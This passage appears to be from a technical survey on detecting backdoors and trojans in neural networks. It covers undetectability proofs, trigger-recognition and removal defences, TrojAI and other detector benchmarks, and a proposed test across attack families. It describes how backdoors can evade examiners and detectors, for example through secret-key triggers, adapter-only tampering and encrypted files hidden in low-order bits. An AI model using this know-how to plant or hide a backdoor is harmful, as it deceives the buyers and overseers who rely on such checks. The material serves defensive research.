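Test accuracy is unlikely to reveal an attack meant to get only one photograph misclassified. Even if that photograph is in the test set, one extra mistake among 10,000 images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A few poisoned examples among thousands of ordinary ones are unlikely to create one of the strongest directions in the weight difference. If the examiner suspects a particular case, the most practical check is to run it and several close variants through both the suspect network and a network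 trained on trusted data. If only the suspect network gets them wrong, the examiner has a good reason to ask for the training data.

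## Allowing for informed attackers and proven limits on detection

Poisoning aimed at a single photograph is hard to detect because it barely changes the network. For some backdoors, researchers have proved that no practical test can reliably tell the backdoored networks from clean ones. Although the proofs cover only certain kinds of network or examiner, and most depend on unproven assumptions from cryptography, they still limit what a good test score can show about a detector.

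### What "detectable in principle" means

Training is partly random, so an honest trainer could produce many different networks from the same data, and so could an attacker. A backdoor is detectable in principle if some test flags the attacker's networks more often than the honest trainer's. The difference between the two rates measures how good the test is:

gap = | P(flag, if backdoored) − P(flag, if clean) |

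With unlimited computing time, the largest gap a test could achieve is the total variation distance between the two trainers' distributions over networks. This distance is 0 if both trainers produce every network with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same network. But a test that takes too long to run is useless, so cryptographers usually consider only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

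Two sets of networks are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible gap. A gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n is a number that sets the level of security.

If no efficient test has a gap larger than e, then an efficient detector that flags a share f of clean networks and a share t of backdoored ones must satisfy t − f ≤ e. With a false positive rate of 1%, it catches at most 1% plus e of the backdoored networks.

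If e is 0.1 percentage points, a detector that flags 10 in every 1,000 clean networks can flag at most 11 in every 1,000 backdoored ones. Even if half of all networks had backdoors, a flagged network would have at most an 11/21, or 52%, chance of having one. The detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most e at every threshold, so the AUC can be no higher than 0.5 + e, or 0.501.

Knowing how the attack works doesn't help an examiner who lacks the attacker's secret key. The examiner could carry out the same attack thousands of times and train a classifier on the results, but the whole process would still be an efficient test, so the limit would apply to it. Encrypted files hidden in random low-order bits also escape detection because the examiner lacks the key.

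### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves three results of this kind. In each, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key for altering an input slightly so that the network changes its answer.

| What the examiner can do | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries and see the answers | Networks from any training procedure | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse |
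| Read all the weights and the training data | Random Fourier Features: one hidden layer with random weights and cosine functions, then a trained output layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, as much modern cryptography also assumes |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights and ReLU functions | It is hard to find certain faint patterns planted in random data |

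The first result covers every kind of network but assumes that the examiner cannot read the weights. Someone who can read them may well notice the backdoor. Even then, no efficient procedure can find an input that activates it, so trigger inversion would fail. An owner who tested a deployed model on secret marker images, as Le Merrer and Trédan proposed, would see no change in its answers.

The other two results hold even against a much stronger examiner, but they cover only very simple networks. Most modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these two backdoors could be made to survive further training.

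Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues reported in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026) that they had extended the idea to two modern types of image classifier. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoors are undetectable.

There is now a proof for some deep networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that even a test with unlimited computing time has only a small gap if the network meets three conditions:

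- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a fixed random matrix to give a shorter list of m numbers.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values usually are.

The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input 100-fold, the gap can be up to about 0.1, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate could still catch up to about 11% of backdoored networks. With 10,000-fold compression, it could catch up to about 2%. The limit is therefore much looser than a cryptographic one unless the compression is extreme.

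This unusual backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a different one that gets almost the same output, which could make a system accept a false match. Honestly trained networks of this design contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows where they are, and the weights need not contain anything unusual for an examiner to find.

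Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in the 2022 result for Random Fourier Features. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as powerful as those the backdoor provides. The backdoor is undetectable, but it may give its owner little advantage over other attackers.

### Recognising a triggered input

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

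1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function f and how often each input occurs.
2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

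In this game the defender has a complete description of the function and one input that may be the trigger. An examiner who inspects a model before use has no particular input to check. Winning the game would therefore let an operator block a triggered request, but it would not let a buyer certify a model in advance.

The random trigger also makes the defender's task easier than it is in practice. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original. Real attackers choose their triggers, as Gu and colleagues did with the yellow square.

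With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the functions are. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender takes a small sample of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it will probably contain no inputs on which the attacker changed the function's output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function.

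The proof implies a failure rate of at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If it affects one in 10,000, the bound is 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 1. Rare backdoors are easier to recognise because they change the function's output on only a few inputs, and a function learned from ordinary examples won't reproduce that change. However, the VC dimension, d, generally grows with the number of weights in a neural network, so the result offers little protection for very large models unless the backdoor is extremely rare.

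This method can also take an impractically long time. An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from random examples, and sometimes defence is much faster than learning. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are the clearest example. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions the tree asks about an input and reject the input if there are too many.

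For example, a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints applies 30 or more tests to at most 1,000/2^30 of random inputs, or about one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path like this in either the original tree or the altered one. Since the original tree rarely uses such paths, a long path is good evidence of a trigger.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient test can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. Neural networks can reproduce any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network scrambled in this way, but an attacker can use other methods.

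One of their examples shows how a backdoor could escape detectors that look for unusual internal activity. The example is a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so no part of the formula looks rarely used. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on. A detector may therefore need to simplify a network before measuring its activity.

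### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe methods that make a backdoor harmless without establishing whether one exists. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The defender works out the answer for a given input from the suspect model's answers to random inputs, and never relies on the model's answer to that input itself.

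Suppose the right answer is 3x + 2 for any x between 0 and 10, but a backdoored model answers 100 instead of 14 when x is 4. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 1 and 9, and gets 5 and 29. A straight line through those answers gives 14 at x = 4. The attacker may have corrupted other points too, so the defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median. The attacker can't corrupt most points without making the model fail an ordinary accuracy test.

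With more than one input feature, the two points the defender chooses must lie on a line with the input of interest, but each must look like an ordinary random input on its own. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas training a new linear model would need more examples for every added feature.

This defence can reduce accuracy. With 100 features, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 unit of a clean model's only if the suspect model is within 0.0005 of the right answer on almost all inputs. Errors grow much faster for curved relationships. For a quadratic function of 100 features, they grow by a factor of roughly 160,000, ignoring constants.

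A related method produces a complete clean model when the correct labels follow certain simple rules, such as a shallow decision tree. In every case, the defender can use a small test set to check everything Goldwasser and colleagues assume about the suspect model. But they also assume that the real data follow a known type of pattern and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Nobody has shown that photographs or ordinary language meet these conditions, so the results are far from a method for cleaning a chatbot.

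Randomised smoothing makes weaker assumptions about the task. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for outputs between −1 and 1, moving an input by a distance r changes this average by at most about 3.84r/σ, where σ is the amount of noise. With σ = 20, a move of size 1 changes the average by at most about 0.19, however the attacker built the model. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows σ can plan for larger changes to the input.

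An attacker can also get around this protection by corrupting the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. Smoothing would still prevent sudden changes between nearby inputs, but the average would be wrong because almost every answer in it was wrong.

Further training is even less dependable. The 2022 paper proves that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that standard training by gradient descent does not change. Reese and colleagues report that the removal methods tried in TrojAI could reduce the threat, but that defenders could not be certain a treated model was clean.

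### When the attacker knows the detector

Detection rates can fall sharply when an attacker knows what a detector measures. For instance, DFBScanner missed most backdoors after its developers changed how they trained the backdoors. The developers were looking for their detector's limits, and a well-informed attacker would also have reason to look for them.

An average over known attacks can therefore be misleading. Suppose a detector catches 99%, 97%, 95% and 20% of the networks produced by four attacks. Its average detection rate is about 78%, but an attacker who has seen the results would choose the fourth attack, so the relevant rate is 20%. Even 20% may be too optimistic, because the attacker could develop a new attack.

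The proofs and the experiments in earlier sections give the two sides different advantages:

| Type of evidence | Who can respond to whom | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a fixed set of attacks | Neither side, once the test begins | A detection rate for those attacks and, with more uncertainty, similar ones |
| Defence in the game of Christiano and colleagues | The attacker knows the defence | Protection against any attacker who follows the rules of the game |
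| Proof that a backdoor is undetectable | The examiner knows everything about the attack except the key | Failure of every test that the proof covers |

Testing a detector on an attack family kept out of its development makes the test more demanding, but the attacks still weren't adapted to the detector. A high score is evidence that the detector learned more than the quirks of its training examples. It doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who studied it and then designed a new attack.

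Detectors can fail to generalise even without an informed attacker. Reese and colleagues report that methods that worked on images often failed on language, and that the TrojAI teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Developers should therefore name the attacks and types of model they tested, and say whether the attacker had access to the detector. If they claim that a detector resists informed attackers, they need either a proof with realistic assumptions or tests in which a separate team tries to defeat it.

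### Guarantees that survive

Comparing a network with an authenticated copy still works against an informed attacker. The undetectability proofs show that a backdoored network can look like the product of some honest training run, but a hash comparison checks whether the file is identical to the one from a particular run. Altered weights differ from the published ones however natural they look, and knowing how the comparison works doesn't help the attacker hide the difference.

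The examiner has to compare the network files directly. In the first 2022 result, an examiner who could send unlimited queries to both the original and the backdoored network would still have no efficient way to find an input where their outputs differ. A trusted copy behind a web interface is therefore much less useful than one the examiner can download.

Comparison, like signatures, does not protect against a dishonest original trainer. The undetectability proofs cover this situation, and Eggen and colleagues also limit their study to cases where no clean model is available.

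In principle, a supplier can prove cryptographically to a buyer who doesn't trust it that it trained a model with an agreed procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. The buyer could supply the random numbers, or several organisations could generate them jointly, in a way that prevents tampering as long as one of them is honest.

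Producing such a proof currently takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof is also useful only to a buyer who knows exactly what training to request and needs someone else's computers to run it, because a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the training has no agreed procedure to check against.

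## Designing a test of generalisation

A claim that a trojan detector generalises may mean only that it works on new networks made in the same way as its training examples, or that it catches a kind of tampering absent from those examples. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, but almost none supports the second. Designing a good test therefore starts with stating which claim is being tested and working out what the developers must not see while they build the detector.

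### Seven claims and what each requires

| The detector works on new | Keep out of development |
|---|---|
| Models of a familiar kind | Networks trained from other random seeds |
| Triggers | Every network with the test triggers |
| Training settings | A range of learning rates, training lengths or batch sizes |
| Architectures | Every network with the test layout |
| Tasks | Every network trained for the test task |
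| Ways of planting a backdoor | Every backdoor planted by the test method |
| Attack families | Every network that attackers changed by the same means |

Development includes choosing features and setting thresholds as well as training. A developer who picks features after seeing how they perform on edited facts can no longer treat edited facts as a held-out attack family.

It also matters whether the developers retrain the detector for the new conditions. Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their three language models. Success in such a test shows that the method for building a detector works on different models, but not that a finished detector would work on a fourth model for which nobody has example backdoors.

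### New models, new triggers and weak backdoors

Even the first claim can fail. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors submitted for TrojAI's February 2021 image round on the practice networks and on two sets that NIST had withheld. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the practice networks and poorly on the withheld ones, which suggests that the detectors had memorised their examples. The team's fifth submission did worse on the practice networks but better on the withheld ones, well enough to meet the round's target.

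Huster and colleagues ran a clean test of whether a detector still works when the trigger changes. They trained 400 small networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and used two very different triggers. The checkerboard changes an image by a small total amount, while the watermark changes no single pixel by much. They trained their linear classifier on half the clean networks and all the networks with one trigger, then tested it on the other clean networks and those with the other trigger.

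| Network design | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC, sorted weights | AUC, unsorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.99 | 0.47 |

With sorted weights, the classifier had clearly learned something that both groups of backdoored networks shared. But the dataset and the two network designs stayed the same, and both triggers worked every time. In TrojAI's round 13, where the data and the triggers changed together, the same method did little better than guessing. A fuller test would change the data and the triggers one at a time to find out which caused the failure.

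Some triggers are also easier to detect than others, even when the practice set includes them. In TrojAI's image round of September 2022, detection accuracy on backdoored networks fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was an Instagram filter. A single score for "unseen triggers" can therefore depend heavily on which triggers the testers choose.

Most tests also leave out backdoors that work only some of the time. A 2023 TrojAI round on question answering included a backdoored model only if its backdoor scored above 0.75 on a measure of success. The test team later collected the rejected models that still answered ordinary questions well. The backdoors in most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on them, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

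This is reassuring, but it did not hold for large language models, where some detectors with perfect scores became much less accurate on weak backdoors. An attacker who expects many chances to use a trigger may accept a low success rate, yet many tests deliberately exclude such attacks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, discarded every attack that did not almost completely ruin the network's performance on images with the trigger. This filter ensures that the test set contains working backdoors, but testers should report results for the discarded attacks separately.

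### New training settings

TrojAI's test team also looked for training settings that made detectors less accurate. For each of the better detectors, the team trained a decision tree to predict whether the detector would be right, using facts about each network such as its learning rate and number of classes. It then calculated how much each fact contributed to the tree's predictions. The table shows how detection accuracy varied in four rounds with training length, measured in epochs (passes through the training data).

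| Round | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 89.4% (under 94 epochs) | 81.4% (94 or more) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 94.1% (under 4) | 74.5% (4 or more) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 82.3% (under 51) | 75.8% (51 or more) |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 53.8% (under 5) | 57.5% (5 or more) |

Detectors were less accurate on networks trained for longer in three of these rounds, and slightly more accurate on them in the fourth. The effect of the learning rate also changed direction between rounds. In the August 2022 round, detectors correctly classified 67.6% of the networks with the lowest learning rates and 85.5% of the rest. In the malware round, their accuracy was 50.0% at high learning rates and 61.0% otherwise. No single correction for training settings would therefore work in every round.

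These figures show correlations, and some are less precise than they look. The August 2022 figures combine about 10,000 verdicts, but these came from 70 detectors judging the same 144 networks. The text of the TrojAI report also contradicts its table by listing the number of training epochs among the settings that made no difference in that round. Coverage was also thin, with about 300 networks in the February 2021 image round for about 900 million possible combinations of the settings under study. To isolate the effect of training length, testers would have to train otherwise identical networks for different numbers of epochs.

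### New architectures

Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors were often insensitive to the choice between well-known architectures. But in most rounds, teams had practice networks with the same architectures as the test networks. Detectors can do much worse on an architecture missing from their training.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARCGEN* on image classifiers that the examiner can only query. Two earlier detectors, MNTD and ULPs, learn a set of inputs for which clean and backdoored networks give different outputs. But networks with different architectures also give different outputs for the same inputs, so a detector may mistake an unfamiliar architecture for tampering or miss real tampering.

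ArcGen passes the outputs through an extra set of trained layers to remove information about the architecture. During training, a second network tries to guess the architecture from the resulting features, and the feature extractor learns to make it fail. In simplified form, the extractor minimises

L_detect − λ L_arch

where L_detect is the error in telling backdoored networks from clean ones, L_arch is the second network's error in guessing the architecture, and λ sets the balance between them. Another part of the training pulls together the features of networks that have the same backdoor but different architectures.

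The table gives AUC scores for traffic-sign classifiers with BadNets patch triggers. The detectors had trained on three other designs.

| Detector | The three familiar designs | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.87–0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ULPs | 0.64–0.92 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| ArcGen | 0.96–0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The extra layers are essential to ArcGen's performance. When Yang and colleagues moved them from the feature extractor to the detector, the overall AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.54.

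Results on a held-out architecture also depend on which designs the detector trained on. ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 was 0.49 after training on two designs and 0.90 after training on one set of three. With a different set, of four designs, it was 0.73, so training on more designs doesn't always help. A tester who tried only one combination could have reported either a failure or a success, so testers should try several and report all the results.

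ArcGen also performed fairly well under two other changes. It scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on unfamiliar designs when the trigger was a pattern of stripes planted by an attack missing from its training. The researchers also trained ArcGen on networks that recognised ten categories of photograph and tested it on networks that recognised ten other categories. The overall AUC was 0.76 for patch triggers and 0.74 for triggers blended into the whole image. All of these tests still involved backdoors in image classifiers.

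### New rounds and new tasks

TrojAI's cross-round experiment is closer to what a buyer would face, because several things change at once. The test team took detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all used image classifiers, and ran them on networks from the other rounds. The next table shows the results for the team from Purdue and Rutgers universities, whose detectors transferred best.

| Detectors submitted for | Round 2 networks | Round 3 networks | Round 4 networks |
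|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 (August 2020) | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| Round 3 (December 2020) | Good for several submissions | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 (February 2021) | Good for some submissions | Fairly good for some | Good |

Other teams' detectors were more specialised. SRI's round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on the earlier rounds, and a University of California San Diego team's round 3 detectors did poorly on the other two rounds.

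In the Purdue–Rutgers results, no detector from round 2 or 3 did well on round 4. Only tests on a later round used networks that a detector's developers could not have seen. Reese and colleagues see the results as progress, since each new set of detectors worked on more rounds. But teams could practise on networks from earlier rounds, so good results on those networks are weak evidence of generalisation.

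The team could not run the same experiment across tasks, because a detector built for images could not process a language model. Huster and colleagues used one method for images, language and reinforcement learning, but they trained a new classifier each time. TrojAI therefore provides evidence that some methods transfer between tasks after retraining, but no evidence that a trained detector transfers without it.

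### New ways of planting a backdoor

A small change in how an attacker plants a backdoor can defeat a detector. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) studied a small language model that writes code. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the backdoored model wrote code that sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The detector first runs a script that compares the model's weights with those of the base model and lists the words most affected by the difference. GPT-6 Astra then reads this one-page list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and decides whether the model does anything else that affects security.

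| Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|
| Original address change, all layers trained | 40 of 47 |
| Address changed to one ending in ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Address changed to a look-alike | 11 of 16 |
| Extra web request added | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Original address change, planted with an adapter | 0 of 48 |

The adapters changed only attention matrices, which explains the result. Half of the script's page comes from the feed-forward part of the model's last layer, so that half was empty. GPT-6 Astra still detected 41 of the 48 backdoors when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs instead. DFBScanner had a similar weakness when attackers left the last layer unchanged. A developer could have predicted both failures by checking which weights each detector reads.

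### Attacks without triggers

No published study appears to have run a finished trojan detector, without changing it or its threshold, on several attack families that need no trigger. Existing evidence covers parts of the question. DFBScanner detected backdoors planted by flipping bits, but those attacks still used triggers. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured loops in networks poisoned without a trigger but did not build a detector.

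Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, and compared several ways of detecting this from the weights. These included PEFTGuard, a detector designed for backdoored adapters, and their own method, TRACE, which measures how closely a weight change resembles known examples of harmful and harmless fine-tuning.

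The matched test in the table compares models trained to comply with harmful requests against models trained to refuse the same requests. The two models in each pair had the same prompts, random seed and training settings. The other columns compare harmful models with harmless ones under progressively less familiar conditions.

| Method | Familiar data | Matched test | Different harmful dataset | Independent data |
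|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| WeightWatch, adapted | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PEFTGuard's AUC of 0.15 means it usually rated the refusing model as more suspicious than the compliant one. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.85, so the scores do contain information about harmful training. But an examiner would have no reason to reverse them without already knowing which models were harmful. Bao and colleagues adapted the methods to their experiment, so this isn't quite a test of an unchanged detector.

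TRACE's high scores don't show generalisation across attack families either, because its reference examples include models trained to comply with harmful requests. It also did better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the test sets probably differed in difficulty.

### What researchers usually test

The lack of cross-family tests is part of a wider pattern of narrow testing. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including methods that remove backdoors or filter inputs as well as detectors. More than 73% of the defences were tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The newest of the five most common test attacks dated from 2021. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affected a clean model.

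The reviewers write in their introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know how the defence works, but by their own count about 58% of papers consider such an attacker. The percentage doesn't show how demanding the tests were, because considering one may mean anything from a short experiment to a serious attempt to break the defence.

Abad and colleagues also ran about 2,800 experiments of their own. Several defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet-1K, and only one defence cut the attack success rate there to 1% or less while keeping the model reasonably accurate. Another defence left the original BadNets attack with a 93.8% success rate in one set of tests. Testers should therefore include old, simple attacks, since a defence that handles a sophisticated attack may still miss a simple one.

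### A procedure for testing across attack families

A chat model is the best subject for a test across attack families, because an image classifier has no facts to edit or safety training to remove. The test could use five families: backdoors, bit flips, hidden files, fact edits and harmful retraining. It would have six steps.

1. Write down which families the detector should catch, which it should miss, and why.
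2. Build clean control models that match the tampered ones as closely as possible.
3. Build the detector without one family, test it on that family, and repeat for each of the others.
4. Fix the detector's code, features and threshold before anyone sees the test results.
5. Have a third party make and keep the test models.
6. Publish every result, including the failures.

The predictions in the first step should follow from what the detector measures. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a method that ranks every word fragment in a model's vocabulary by a measure of the weight change and takes the top one as part of the trigger. This method should work on backdoors with word triggers and miss hidden files. After a fact edit, it might rank the edited subject's name highly, because the name sets off the new answer much as a trigger sets off a backdoor.

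Attacks that a detector is expected to miss are as useful in a test as attacks it is expected to catch. If a detector of word triggers scored 0.9 on models containing hidden files, it would probably be picking up an accidental difference between the clean and tampered models, such as having been saved with different software.

### Building matched controls

Each tampered model needs a harmless counterpart that someone made in almost the same way.

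| Attack family | Tampered model | Matched harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Fine-tuned on poisoned examples | Fine-tuned on the same prompts with correct answers |
| Bit flips | Has chosen bits flipped to do damage | Has as many random flips in the same bit positions, with no measurable effect |
| Hidden files | Has an encrypted file in its lowest bits | Has random numbers in the same bits |
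| Fact edits | Has a false answer inserted | Has a true correction inserted with the same tool |
| Harmful retraining | Trained to comply with harmful requests | Trained to refuse the same requests |

The testers should also compare the tampered models with ordinary clean ones. A detector that cannot distinguish false edits from true ones may still distinguish edited models from unedited ones, which is enough to show a buyer that someone has edited the model. The hidden-file pair checks the test itself. A detector without the key should have an AUC of about 0.5 on this pair, and a very different result would mean that the two groups of models differ in some other way.

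Bulut built unusually careful controls for backdoors. Each backdoored model had a clean partner with the same random seed and tasks, and only the answers to prompts containing the trigger phrase differed. The detector flagged 7 of 320 separately trained clean models. Bulut also trained clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored models' training answers did, but only where the prompt asked for one. The detector flagged 2 of 320 models in one version of this test and 3 of 320 in the other, so it was not simply reacting to words in the training data.

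As another check, Bulut removed evidence from the page that GPT-6 Astra read. Without the rows that showed the changed address, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. When Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. This is direct evidence that the verdicts depended on signs of the backdoor. Developers of other detectors could run a similar check by deleting the features they believe matter.

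Models trained by the same procedure can still differ in how much their weights change. In Bao and colleagues' matched test, the two groups had the same prompts, seeds and settings, yet the size of the weight change alone separated them with an AUC of 0.74. Testers should therefore measure the size of every weight change and pair each tampered model with a clean one whose change is about as large. They should also report the AUC of size alone, because a detector that scores no higher may be measuring only size.

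### How training length can produce a high score

Suppose a developer trains clean models for 1,000 steps and tampered ones for 1,500, because the tampered ones have extra examples to learn. The detector's score is the size of the weight change, which grows with training. It averages 10 for the clean models and 12.3 for the tampered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUC is

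AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the two groups, s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here the AUC is Φ(2.3/√2) = Φ(1.63), or about 0.95.

To find out what the detector measures, the developer also trains clean models for 1,500 steps and tampered ones for 1,000. The table shows the results for this detector and a second one. The second detector's score rises by 1.8 with the longer training and by 0.5 with tampering.

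| Comparison | Responds only to training length | Responds to both |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered, 1,500 steps, against clean, 1,000 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clean, 1,500 steps, against clean, 1,000 steps | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tampered against clean, both 1,500 steps | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Tampered against clean, both 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Tampered, 1,000 steps, against clean, 1,500 steps | 0.05 | 0.18 |

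Both detectors score 0.95 on the original test, so it can't distinguish them. When the clean and backdoored models have had equal training, the first detector is no better than guessing and the second is only slightly useful. Both would usually rate a briefly trained backdoored model as safer than a clean model with more training.

The threshold would also fail for models trained for longer. At a threshold of 12, the first detector flags about 2% of clean models trained for 1,000 steps, but about 62% of those trained for 1,500. A buyer who relied on the published false positive rate would reject most clean models from a supplier who trained for 1,500 steps.

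### Keeping the test models secret

TrojAI is a good model for independent testing. NIST ran each team's detector in an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. It did not send the test networks to the teams, because people could then have examined the networks by hand. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores, which might have let them fit their detectors to the test set. The test team therefore compared results on that set with results on another set of hidden networks, and found no sign that this had happened.

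A cross-family test needs stricter rules, because developers could use even one score on a held-out family to guide the next version of their detector. They should submit once, with a fixed threshold. Bulut did something similar without a third party, fixing the detector, its threshold and the success criteria before building the test models.

TrojAI also required official submissions to include software for retraining the detector on new networks. A third party could use such software to retrain the detector with each family left out in turn, without the developers' help. But the developers would still know the five families and might choose features with all of them in mind. The third party could solve this by adding a sixth family and revealing it only after the submission.

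### The results table

The blank table below has one row for a detector built only on backdoors and five rows for detectors each built on four families. "Seen" means that the detector was trained on other models from that family.

| Detector built on | Backdoors | Bit flips | Hidden files | Fact edits | Harmful retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors only | Seen: … | Held out: … | Held out: … | Held out: … | Held out: … |
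| All except backdoors | Held out: … | Seen: … | Seen: … | Seen: … | Seen: … |
| All except bit flips | Seen: … | Held out: … | Seen: … | Seen: … | Seen: … |
| All except hidden files | Seen: … | Seen: … | Held out: … | Seen: … | Seen: … |
| All except fact edits | Seen: … | Seen: … | Seen: … | Held out: … | Seen: … |
| All except harmful retraining | Seen: … | Seen: … | Seen: … | Seen: … | Held out: … |

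Each cell should give the AUC against ordinary clean models and against the matched harmless ones, the share of tampered models flagged at the fixed threshold, and the false positive rate for each kind of control. It should also give the number of models, since a perfect score on a handful of models is weak evidence.

The first row tests whether a trojan detector works on other attacks without changes. The diagonal starting at "All except backdoors" tests whether training on several attack families helps the detector recognise a new one. If the diagonal scores are high and the held-out scores in the first row are low, the method can generalise but needs more varied examples than backdoors alone provide.

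Testers shouldn't average the cells into one score or reverse an AUC that falls below 0.5. ArcGen's overall AUC on traffic signs was 0.87, but its AUC on EfficientNetB0 models was 0.62, so the overall figure would give a buyer of one of those models far too much confidence. An AUC of 0.15, like PEFTGuard's, is a more serious warning than 0.5, because a buyer who trusted the detector would tend to choose the harmful model.

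## Measuring false alarms and choosing sample sizes

A detector meant to catch many kinds of tampering is also likely to flag many harmless models. One such design runs a separate detector for each attack family and raises an alarm if any of them does. If five detectors each flag 5% of clean models and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. To keep the total near 5%, each detector can flag only about 1% of clean models, and each will then miss more attacks.

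The alternative is to measure how far a model departs from clean examples and flag anything unusual, but this can flag harmless models too. Tanveer ran a check for outlying rows and dominant singular values on three altered Llama models. One had edited weights, one had a backdoor from poisoned data, and one had only harmless fine-tuning. The check flagged all three. The most extreme row lay 14.6 standard deviations from the average in the poisoned model and 14.1 in the harmless one.

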